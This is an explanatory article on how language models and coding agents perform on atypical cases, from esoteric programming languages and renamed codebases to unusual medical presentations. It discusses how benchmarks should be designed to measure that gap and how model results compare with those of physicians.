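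When Sharma and colleagues made the agents write Brainfuck directly instead of generating it with a program in another language, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Generating the Brainfuck with JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as with Python. For GPT-5.4, running code freely seems to account for the improvement from 6% to 36%, and generating Brainfuck with another language for the rise from 36% to 99%. This division is rough because the agents also had three submissions and could reuse their work from earlier problems.

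Coding skill did carry over, but partly because the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which isn't possible for every kind of atypical case. The results also weaken the scarcity account. Brainfuck has 2,028 tagged projects on GitHub, far more than the other three languages, but it was the hardest, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents.

### When `print` and `len` trade places

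A common language can also produce atypical cases. In Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it, so `print(len("cat"))` displays 3. But Python lets a programmer swap the two names with one line:

`len, print = print, len`

After this line, `print` returns the length of its input, and `len` displays its input. The right way to display the length of "cat" is now `len(print("cat"))`, where `print` returns 3 and `len` displays it. The familiar version, `print(len("cat"))`, displays "cat" and then stops with an error, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length.

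The line that swaps the names determines which code is correct, and taking it into account requires no new knowledge. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 such problems from real Python functions. For each one, they compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Every model they tested in this way, including several versions of GPT-3, gave the wrong code the higher probability every time.

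In some model families, larger models preferred the wrong code more strongly. One would expect this if larger models had learned the usual meaning of `print` better without learning to give the swap more weight. Models trained specifically on code did not clearly show this pattern.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude models 10 to 18%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the models were favoring the familiar version. Because these models are more than three years old and none of them could run the code, the result is much better evidence of what causes the error than of how often current models make it.

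### Functions that don't exist

Libraries are collections of ready-made functions. To use a function, a model has to produce its exact name and inputs, which it can't always work out from general programming skill. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) reports that code models made more mistakes with library functions that appeared less often in code. Even models that did well on common functions and general coding tests had high error rates on rare functions. They invented functions, called the wrong one, or used the right one incorrectly.

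The gap is largest for functions that no public code contains. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small code models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. The models invented functions in about 13% of calls to outside libraries and 85% of calls to the project's own code. The models could hardly have learned the private project's function names in training, so they had to guess. An agent that can search the project's files has a much easier task, so these rates don't apply to it.

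### Famous projects in disguise

Most professional programming involves changing a large existing codebase, and benchmarks for this skill have mostly used famous codebases. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, a popular tool for building websites. A model must fix each problem so that the project's tests pass. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 differ on average by 88 percentage points in the esoteric languages, but they score 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

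One reason may be that models have seen the answers. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. Each model reproduced details of at least some of the original fixes. When given part of one sentence from a Django task, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the programmers had added.

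Some of the tests are also flawed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious problems in 59%. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct program could fail.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026) disguised the projects to measure how much familiarity helps. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept the bug and the tests the same. An action in the table is one step by the agent, such as opening a file or running a command.

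| | Original: solved | Disguised: solved | Original: actions | Disguised: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, new tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 16 | 17 |

(Gemini's results cover only the 300 tasks that models seemed to remember best, which may be why its score fell most.)

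Chen and colleagues analyzed two models' extra actions in detail and found that more than 80% involved navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, but submitted the same fix both times. Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the problem description made little or no difference to the number of tasks solved.

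But a good name also carries information. `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, and `LedgerSuite` doesn't, so renaming could slow down even a programmer who had never seen Django. The new tasks in the last row, which date from after GPT-5.4 mini's release, help check this. Disguising them did not reduce the model's score, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder. The check is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks. The same proportional drop as on the older tasks would have left it with 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

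Models also differ in how much code they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification, then measured how much of the new code matched an existing public version by counting matching sequences of 12 tokens. For Claude Fable 5, the highest overlap was 98%, and 30 results overlapped by more than half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest was 14%. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which uses different tasks, compared agents' solutions with the original ones and found no sign of word-for-word copying.

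### Code that models can't have seen

Testing models on private code avoids the problem of memorized answers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes 731 tasks from public projects and 276 from private codebases bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, so it appears to do much worse on unfamiliar code.

However, the two scores probably don't come from the same settings. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a summary by the company that built the test, lists GPT-5's public score as only 23.3%. It gives a more direct comparison for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 22.7% on public code and 17.8% on private code.

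By autumn 2026, agents were solving far more of the private tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 43.4% of the private tasks, 15.7 points below its public score, according to Morph, a software vendor that read Scale AI's rankings on September 14. Muse Spark 1.1 led both rankings but scored 10 points lower on private code than on public code. Some of the progress since 2025 may come from changes in the software that runs the agents.

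These gaps aren't typicality gaps in the strict sense, because nobody matched the private tasks to public ones of equal difficulty. The public scores also have problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the test. The reviewers found that around a quarter of the tasks had flaws other than tests that were too easy to pass. Yet the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score that high suggests that models pass some tests whose requirements the instructions don't fully state, which they could do by guessing well or by having seen the code before.

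The autumn results suggest that agents can work in unfamiliar codebases but solve fewer tasks there and take more steps. The size of the drop is uncertain, but 5 to 16 points is more believable than the 26 points suggested by GPT-5's two scores from 2025.

### Why running the code helps

A model that gives a single answer has to account for the unusual detail on the first try. An agent that runs its code can start with the default answer and find out from the output that it's wrong. For example, if `len` and `print` have been swapped and the agent writes `print(len("cat"))`, the code prints "cat" and then raises an error.

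The error is such strong evidence that it can overcome a strong default even if the model underweights it. Suppose an agent favors the familiar line by 20 to 1, and the error is 10,000 times as likely if that line is wrong as if it is right. In the toy model from the discussion of familiar problems, an agent that gave the evidence half weight would multiply the odds that the line is wrong by 100 (the square root of 10,000), and so would reject it by 5 to 1.

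Trying again without feedback helps much less. Sharma and Chopra had GPT-5.4 attempt each Befunge-98 problem eight times. It solved 5.0% of the problems on a typical attempt and 8.8% at least once. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 5% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved about 34%. Instead, the model mostly solved the same few problems each time and failed the rest.

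Written advice did not add much either. When a second model read the error messages and explained them, the results were no better than when the first model read them itself. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of agents, written advice to generate Brainfuck from Python left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 problems out of 80, but a small library of working Python helpers raised its score to 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 problems to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library.

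An agent also has to be able to use the feedback from running its code. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times agents could run their code on each problem. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both, even with unlimited runs.

Feedback reveals only the mistakes that a test triggers. Brainfuck programs that agents wrote by hand often passed the agents' own quick checks but failed the hidden tests on unusual inputs. An agent that overlooks an unusual case when writing a program may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

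## How can a test sample unusual cases on purpose?

Suppose 5% of the cases in a test are atypical, and a model gets 98% of the typical ones right but only 40% of the atypical ones. Its overall score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. A second model that gets 95.1% of both kinds right has the same score and no typicality gap. If the first model's accuracy on atypical cases rose from 40% to 60%, its overall score would rise by only one percentage point.

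Scoring the atypical cases separately solves this problem only if there are enough of them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy is *p*₁ on ordinary cases and *p*₂ on atypical ones, with an average of *p̄*, a standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

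Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 62 cases per group, or 124 in total. A random sample with 5% atypical cases would need about 1,240 cases to include 62 atypical ones, although the extra ordinary cases make the comparison more precise, so a random sample of 500 to 900 might be enough in practice. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 690 cases per group, and a random sample would need nearly 14,000 cases to include that many atypical ones.

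Many tests don't sample at random, and their selection rules can remove rare items before anyone runs a model. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) audited ten benchmarks from areas such as search and product recommendation. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came from. One of the seven, WN18RR, tests how well models fill in missing links between word meanings. About half of the meanings it left out had only one link in the training data, compared with 8% of those it kept.

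### Seven ways to find unusual cases

The table compares seven ways to build a test around unusual cases. The imaginary organ comes from *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* by Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025).

| Method | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample every category equally | Auger and Scott's headache patients | Accuracy on each rare category | Can miss atypical cases of common categories |
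| Have experts grade atypicality | Shikino and colleagues' four levels | Whether accuracy falls as cases become less typical | Experts may partly be grading difficulty |
| Sample by frequency in text | Kandpal and colleagues' document counts | Whether errors follow exposure in training | Requires access to the training text or a good substitute |
| Change one detail | MedEinst | Whether a model uses that detail | The edited case may be ambiguous or unrealistic |
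| Invent the subject | The Glianorex, an imaginary organ | What a model can do without stored facts | Says little about unusual cases in real life |
| Use a natural experiment | Doyle and Tucker's state laws | How models handle common and uncommon versions of real rules | The versions may also differ in complexity |
| Have experts choose cases likely to defeat models | ClinEdge | That serious failures exist | Can't show how common they are |

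Equal sampling also penalizes a model whose predictions reflect how common each disease is. A test that includes only patients with rare diseases can't detect false alarms, since a model could do well by diagnosing a rare disease in everyone. The test in *RareLens* (2026) therefore includes 114,689 patients without a rare disease and 42,836 with one.

Expert grading is slow, but a program can replace some of it by measuring how closely each patient fits the standard profile of the disease, as Eiz AlDin and colleagues did. With either method, it would help to have a second group of experts rate each case's difficulty, and then to compare typical and atypical cases of similar difficulty.

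Paired tests need fewer cases because each case has its own control. To detect the same fall from 90% to 70%, a researcher needs about 37 pairs if the model never gets the atypical version right when it gets the ordinary one wrong. If the two results are unrelated, the researcher needs about 65.

An additional experiment by Mayer and colleagues shows why a test needs both the ordinary and the unusual image in each pair. The researchers asked three models which medical decision to make instead of what an image showed, and this time all three did better on the unusual images than on the ordinary ones. The models' reasoning suggested that they usually picked the more cautious option, which was right for unusual anatomy and wrong for ordinary anatomy. If the test had included only the unusual images, the models would have seemed to recognize the abnormality. The experiment was small and exploratory,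 and Mayer and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how they worded the questions.

### Questions about an imaginary organ

A test can use questions about something that doesn't exist, so models can't have memorized the answers. For the Glianorex test, a physician made up an organ and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote multiple-choice questions about it in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The test has 488 four-option questions, in both English and French.

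Neither the models nor the physicians who took the test had seen the textbooks. Guessing would give a score of about 25%. Two physicians each got 27% on a sample of 100 questions. The models, most from 2023 and 2024, averaged 64%.

To find out how, Griot and colleagues removed the questions and gave DeepSeek-V3 only the four answer options. It still picked the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the questions were included. The options alone therefore account for about half of its advantage over random guessing. Its written reasoning included the observation that very specific options are often correct in exams and the assumption that diseases of the Glianorex resemble real autoimmune diseases.

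The 64% may overstate how well a model could do on an ordinary exam from the options alone, because language models wrote these questions and other language models may be good at recognizing which option a model would write as the right answer. Still, showing a model the options without the questions is an easy way to check any multiple-choice test, and so is shuffling the options. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options for M-ARC's 100 questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same.

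The Glianorex test has no typical and atypical patients to compare, but a researcher could add them. Models would first read the textbook, then diagnose one patient with the usual symptoms of a Glianorex disease and one without them. Neither patient would resemble anything about the Glianorex in the training text, so if models still did better on the typical patient, there would have to be another explanation.

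### How CUPCase turned case reports into a test

Doctors publish reports about patients they find instructive, so medical journals are a convenient source of unusual cases. In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) built a test from 3,562 reports from the *Journal of Medical Case Reports*, published between 2012 and 2020. The cases include rare diseases, unusual presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment, but the test doesn't separate these groups.

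The researchers made each report into a question in four steps:

1. A script extracted the section describing the patient.
2. GPT-4o-mini recorded the final diagnosis separately and removed it from the text, along with anything that happened afterward.
3. The researchers read 35 random cases and found that five still named the diagnosis. They ran a second prompt to remove it, read another 35 cases and found no more.
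4. A program converted each diagnosis into a list of 768 numbers, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings, and found the four closest matches among 94,766 entries in a standard catalog of diagnoses. The researchers discarded the closest match, since it was probably the right answer in other words, and used the next three as wrong options.

Checking 35 cases and finding none that name the diagnosis is fairly weak evidence that the rest don't either. If 8% of all the cases, or nearly 300, still named it, a sample of 35 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

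The wrong options are a bigger problem. One patient has Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that often causes skin cancers, and one of the wrong options is "Goniosynechiae, right eye", a kind of adhesion inside the eye. A doctor would be unlikely to confuse the two. The right option is also worded as in the case report, while the wrong ones use the catalog's formal style, such as "Urticaria, unspecified". A model might pick the right answer because its wording differs from the others. Perets and colleagues do not report testing models on the options alone.

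### What a score on CUPCase means

Perets and colleagues tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with four options and on written diagnoses. A program called BERTScore measured how similar each written diagnosis was to the right answer. The last row of the table shows how similar the test's wrong options are to the right answers by the same measure.

| | Multiple choice: correct | Written diagnosis: similarity to right answer |
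|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.7% | 72.7 |
| Meditron-70B (a medical model) | 85.6% | 59.8 |
| Meerkat (a small medical model) | 77.5% | 51.1 |
| The test's wrong options | | 68 to 70 |

GPT-4o's 76.4 doesn't mean that it diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly, since a wrong diagnosis from the catalog gets nearly 70. (The comparison is rough, because a model's written answer may include extra words that lower its score.)

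The multiple-choice scores look high for unusual cases, and even the weakest model got more than three-quarters right. GPT-4o scored 77% after reading only the first fifth of each case. Perets and colleagues see this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis, but it could also mean that the options made the correct answer easy to guess.

In a later experiment, the score depended heavily on the scoring rule. In *NSIDDx*, Singh (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, list five possible diagnoses for each of 500 CUPCase patients. The list included the right diagnosis for 75.2% of patients when scored by similarity of meaning, but only 6.6% when the wording had to match exactly. Exact matching is too strict because it rejects synonyms. The similarity measure is probably too lenient, because related diseases often have similar names, and Perets and colleagues had used a similar measure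 to find wrong answers.

CUPCase also has no ordinary cases for comparison, so even with perfect scoring it could measure how well models diagnose the patients in published case reports, but not whether they would do better on typical patients.

### When the official answer is doubtful

Perets and colleagues asked two physicians to each review one of GPT-4o's errors. In the first case, GPT-4o had diagnosed a 48-year-old woman with balantidiasis, a parasitic infection, while the official answer was suspected lupus with kidney disease. But tests had found the parasite in her urine three times, and the physician said the infection could explain many of her symptoms. The title of the original case report names both conditions, so GPT-4o's answer was apparently partly correct. The physician who reviewed the second case said it would be difficult even for an experienced doctor.

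The same team found a similar problem in a later test, which asks for the next step in a patient's care instead of the diagnosis. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) report that their best system failed about a third of the 500 questions. They had a language model sort these failures, and it classed only 2% of all the answers as clinical mistakes. In one failure, the system recommended an MRI scan for a lump beside the knee. The patient's doctors had ordered an X-ray and an ultrasound first and the MRI later, so the answer counted as wrong. The true share of clinical mistakes is probably higher, because the researchers told the sorting model to give the system the benefit of the doubt and no clinician checked how it sorted the failures.

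The system's score also depended on the grader. It was 67.2% with a DeepSeek model and 58.0% with GPT-5.6. This 9-point difference is larger than the system's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, the best commercial model in the comparison.

Doubtful answers in the answer key can by themselves create a gap between scores on ordinary and unusual cases. If the key is wrong for 10% of the unusual cases and 2% of the ordinary ones, a model that is always right will score 8 points lower on the unusual cases. To prevent this, test builders can have several experts answer each case independently before any model does, and set aside the cases on which they disagree.

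### Keeping only the cases that models fail

A test builder with plenty of candidate cases might first run a model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong. This makes the test harder, but it can also make the model look worse on unusual cases than on typical ones when it isn't.

Suppose a model gets 80% of both ordinary and unusual cases right. In each group, half the cases are easy and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 65%. A test builder runs the model once and keeps only the unusual cases it fails. About seven-eighths of these will be hard, so the model will get about 69% of them right on a second attempt. Compared with the unfiltered ordinary cases, that seems to show a gap of 11 points. If the builder counted the model's first answers instead, the gap would be 80 points, because the model got every one of the kept cases wrong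 the first time.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a program that filters out test items a model could solve with superficial clues. Filtering a test of whether one sentence follows from another lowered the best score by 30 points. Some of that drop may be a fair correction, since the clues had made the original test too easy. But *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filtering can also remove all the items that test a skill the filtering model has already mastered. In a test of unusual cases, it would remove the kinds that models handle well.

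Filtering can also be unfair to particular models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering. A filtered test could be especially hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. Li studied tests that drop a question when enough models in a panel answer it correctly. If the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model can lose points but can't gain any by being on the panel, compared with having an outside model in its place.

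### Cases that models have already seen

Published case reports may be in a model's training text along with their diagnoses. All the CUPCase reports appeared years before GPT-4o, and Perets and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models trained on them. Leaked answers would tend to make the typicality gap look smaller than it is, since doctors seldom publish reports about ordinary patients.

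One precaution is to use only cases that became public after a model's training cutoff. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online forums where verified doctors answer questions. Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff. Memorized answers could explain this, but so could changes in medical knowledge, and giving the models relevant documents recovered much of the loss.

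Publication dates need checking too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gathered 1,372 skin disease reports listed as published in 2025 or later, then excluded 96 because the report or an earlier draft had been public before 2025.

Older cases are still useful if researchers can measure how much seeing them in training affects a model's accuracy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes comparing each model's accuracy on cases from before and after its own training cutoff. Cutoffs differ between models, so the same case can be old for one model and new for another, which helps separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the case.

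*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead gave models the title and first sentence of a case report and asked for the second sentence. It concluded that the models were unlikely to have memorized the reports directly. This check can miss a model that remembers the diagnosis but not the wording.

Publishing a test creates the same problem for later models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) released 30% of their medical cases and kept 70% private. To see what leakage would look like, they gave one model the public cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern.

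### Reweighting for real cases and for harm

A test with equal numbers of ordinary and atypical cases is good for measuring the gap, but its overall score doesn't estimate accuracy in practice. The model from the start of this section would score 69% on such a test (the average of 98% and 40%). To estimate its accuracy in a real setting, multiply its accuracy on each kind of case by that kind's share of real cases, and add the results:

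$$\text{expected accuracy}=\sum_k (\text{real share of kind } k)\times(\text{accuracy on kind } k)$$

This gives the original 95.1% in a clinic where 5% of patients are atypical, and 86.4% in a hospital where 20% are. The share of atypical patients has to come from patient records or similar data, because the test's builder chose the proportions in the test.

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of case that the test leaves out. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on a test that omits atypical cases. If atypical cases are 5% of real cases, B must lead by more than 38 points on them to be better overall, but if they are half of real cases, B needs a lead of just over 2 points. Li found a reversal like this in WN18RR after restoring the missing word meanings, which made up 63% of the possible answers. But it was the only reversal among 15 comparisons, and it did not appear with another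 common scoring method.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate thousands of possible medical actions, then gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of them atypical, and the model makes 19 errors on the 950 ordinary patients and 30 on the atypical ones. If the errors on ordinary patients are all mild and those on atypical patients are all severe, the weighted harm is 19 for the first group and 720 for the second. The model would be 95.1% accurate overall, but 97% of the weighted harm would fall on the 5% of patients who are atypical.

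Real errors would be more mixed than this, and the weights are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because anyone had measured that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A test should give results for several sets of weights. It should also count omissions, which caused more than 80% of the severe errors in their study.

### What a test of unusual cases should report

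The table lists what a reader should look for in any test of this kind, with CUPCase as an example.

| What to report | CUPCase |
|---|---|
| Whether the cases are rare categories, atypical cases of common categories, or familiar-looking cases with a decisive detail | Mixes different kinds without labels |
| Where the cases came from, and whether models' answers decided which ones to keep | One journal, 2012 to 2020, with no selection by models' answers |
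| Results on ordinary cases of similar difficulty | None |
| The number of cases in each group and the margin of error for the gap | 3,562 unusual cases, but no gap to measure |
| How often independent experts agree with the official answers | Not measured, and at least one answer is doubtful |
| Results under more than one scoring rule, and on the options alone | Two scoring rules, but no options-only test |
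| When each case became public, each model's training cutoff, and results on private cases | All cases public, with exposure in training not ruled out |
| Results weighted by the real mix of cases and by harm | None |

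## Are unusual cases harder for models than for people?

A model that gets 90% of ordinary medical cases right and 50% of atypical ones may have no special weakness, because doctors might do just as badly on the same cases. To find out how much of the gap is specific to models, researchers need to give both sets of cases to models and to experts. This table uses invented numbers to show what a weakness specific to models would look like.

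| | Canonical cases | Atypical cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The expert's drop suggests that these atypical cases are about 15 points harder even for a skilled person. The model's score drops 25 points more than the expert's, and this difference is its excess gap. If the model had scored 75% on the atypical cases, it would have no excess gap, and its lower score on them would not suggest a defect in models.

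The excess gap can mislead when the two groups have very different scores. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, the federal judges followed the minority rule 77% of the time and the majority rule only 46% of the time, so their gap was −31 points. GPT-5 made no mistakes under either rule, but its excess gap is still 31 points. Equal drops in accuracy can also mean different increases in errors. A fall from 95% to 85% triples the number of errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% raises it by less than a quarter. The comparison is easiest to interpret when people's and models' scores move in opposite directions.

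### How often doctors miss atypical patients

Doctors have trouble with atypical patients. People who have a heart attack without chest pain tend to get a late diagnosis, and they die in hospital more often than those with typical pain. But deaths are a poor measure of missed diagnoses, because many of these patients are old or have diabetes and are at greater risk even with prompt treatment.

Overall figures for diagnostic error are also high. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* cites studies in which autopsies contradicted the doctors' diagnosis in at least 25% of cases, and in which diagnostic errors contributed to about 10% of deaths. It adds that atypical presentations are common in outpatient clinics and carry a higher risk of error. The autopsy figure probably overstates the usual error rate, since doctors have more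 reason to request an autopsy when they are unsure why someone died. None of these figures separates typical patients from atypical ones.

Studies that start from known mistakes can't supply the missing number either. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients with some disease are atypical, and doctors miss 30% of those and 5% of the rest. They will miss 30 atypical patients and 45 typical ones. A researcher who collected only the missed cases would find that 40% were atypical, but couldn't work out the 25-point gap between the two miss rates without knowing how many patients of each kind the doctors had diagnosed correctly.

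Doctors had initially misdiagnosed all 25 patients in Shikino and colleagues' study. GPT-4 listed the right disease for 11 of them, but this is not a fair comparison, because the doctors' failures were part of the reason these cases were available, and GPT-4 received the full written history and could name five diseases. The study's introduction mentions earlier work in which ChatGPT correctly diagnosed over 90% of typical cases of common diseases, and other work in which GPT-4 did about as well as physicians on complex cases, but there is still no human score on the atypical patients.

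The researchers had also planned to check how often GPT-4's list included the doctors' original mistake, which would have shown whether people and the model go wrong in the same way. The "misdiagnoses" column in their summary table doesn't seem to give this figure. Its entries (2, 5, 3 and 5) match the numbers of patients at each level listed as GPT-4's failures in the same table. Those failures include the man with HIV, whose disease GPT-4 ranked fifth.

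Doctors can also fixate on a familiar answer. Shidara and colleagues report that the five physicians who took M-ARC averaged only 66%. However, the test can't show how many of their errors came from its traps.

### Microsoft's system and the journal cases

The best evidence that unusual cases are not especially hard for AI comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, researchers compared it with physicians on more than 300 "highly unusual and confusing" cases and on a set of emergency admissions (Lapid 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*).

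In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested starts with a brief summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions and order tests, and a program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record. When the system settles on a diagnosis, another program rates it from 1 to 5 against the official answer, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The hard cases come from the *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

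The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | More typical emergency cases | Complex journal cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 47% | 36% | 11 points |
| MAI-DxO | 80% | 83% | −3 points |

The physicians scored 11 points lower on the hard cases and MAI-DxO scored 3 points higher, so its excess gap is −14 points. The 3-point rise could easily be chance, since the margin of error on 304 cases is about 4 points before allowing for uncertainty in the emergency score. But even if its score had not changed, MAI-DxO would still compare well with the physicians.

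The 36% is for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Those without them scored 22%. The 11-point drop is a fair comparison only if the physicians could also use references for the emergency cases. Otherwise, the drop should be measured from 47% to 22%, which is 25 points.

Nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, so these are not strictly typicality gaps. The emergency cases come from hospital records that resemble discharge summaries and may leave out facts that a long journal article would include. Missing facts could have lowered MAI-DxO's score on the easier patients and hidden a gap.

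The gatekeeper may also have made unusual patients look more ordinary. When someone orders a test that the case record doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, and for a patient with a known disease, that might well be the result a textbook patient would have. Such results would help physicians too, but perhaps less than they would help a system that orders different tests.

The physicians were also generalists working alone, while the journal's cases come from many specialties. A hospital would normally send a patient with a mysterious blood disorder to a blood specialist, whose accuracy might fall much less. EconoTimes notes that the comparison included no specialist teams.

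Finally, the underlying model may have seen some of the journal cases and their diagnoses during training. The hospital records are less likely to have been in its training data, because researchers need permission to use them. To show the same 11-point drop as the physicians, MAI-DxO would have had to score 69% on the journal cases. Memory would have to account for about 43 of its correct diagnoses, or one in six, to remove the difference between the two gaps, which is possible but a lot.

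An earlier study in *Science* used randomly selected emergency patients instead of journal cases or patients chosen for difficulty, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. In it, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared second opinions from doctors and from OpenAI's o1. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67% of the patients and the doctors for 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). There were only 76 patients, so the size of the lead is uncertain. A random sample should contain about the usual share of atypical patients, but the overall scores don't show how well the model or the doctors did on them.

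### Rare in life and rare in text

Two earlier comparisons gave the opposite result from MAI-DxO's.

| | People's gap | Models' gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered riddles (average of nine models) | −30 points | 34 points | 64 points |
| Images of unusual anatomy (GPT-5) | 8 points | 36 points | 28 points |
| Complex journal cases (MAI-DxO) | 11 points | −3 points | −14 points |

A likely reason is that "unusual" means something different in each test. Doctors learn partly from the patients they meet, so a disease they have never seen is unfamiliar even if they once read about it. A language model learns from text, so what is unfamiliar to it depends on what people have written. The diseases doctors rarely see are often not the ones people rarely write about.

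| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| Common in life | A heart attack with crushing chest pain | The need to bring the car to a car wash |
| Rare in life | Scurvy with bleeding gums | A patient who has always lived on a space station |

Many doctors in rich countries will never treat scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. But historians of seafaring and textbook authors have described it at length, and a model may have read more about scurvy than about many diseases that a doctor sees every week. The journal's case records are similar, because editors choose cases that will teach readers something, and other doctors then cite and discuss them. A case can baffle a generalist and still closely match descriptions that a model has read many times.

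The car wash is the reverse. Everyone who has used one knows the car has to be there, so hardly anyone writes it down. The situations in the altered riddles are also common in life and rare in text, since people often arrive somewhere on a Friday and leave on a Monday, but nobody publishes a riddle about it.

If this explanation is right, models should have the largest advantage over doctors on diseases that doctors rarely see but that are often written about. Physicians did better with references, which fits this explanation, because the references gave them some of the same text that models learn from. The MAI-DxO results don't test the explanation directly, though. Researchers would have to count how often each disease appears in patient records and in training text, then check which count better predicts each group's errors.

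A model can also miss a disease that is common in text. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, describes a patient with frequent falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and seldom ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

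GPT-5 could almost certainly have named bleeding gums as a symptom of scurvy, so its mistake looks more like the Einstellung effect than a lack of knowledge. The weak legs and falls suggested a nerve problem, and GPT-5 seems to have stuck with that explanation even though nerve disease can't easily explain why someone's teeth fall out. DoNews reports that GPT-5 and o3 kept to their initial hypothesis for too long in some of the cases the researchers reviewed. Doctors make this mistake too, so the scurvy case is not evidence of a weakness unique to models.

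### Mistakes that people rarely make

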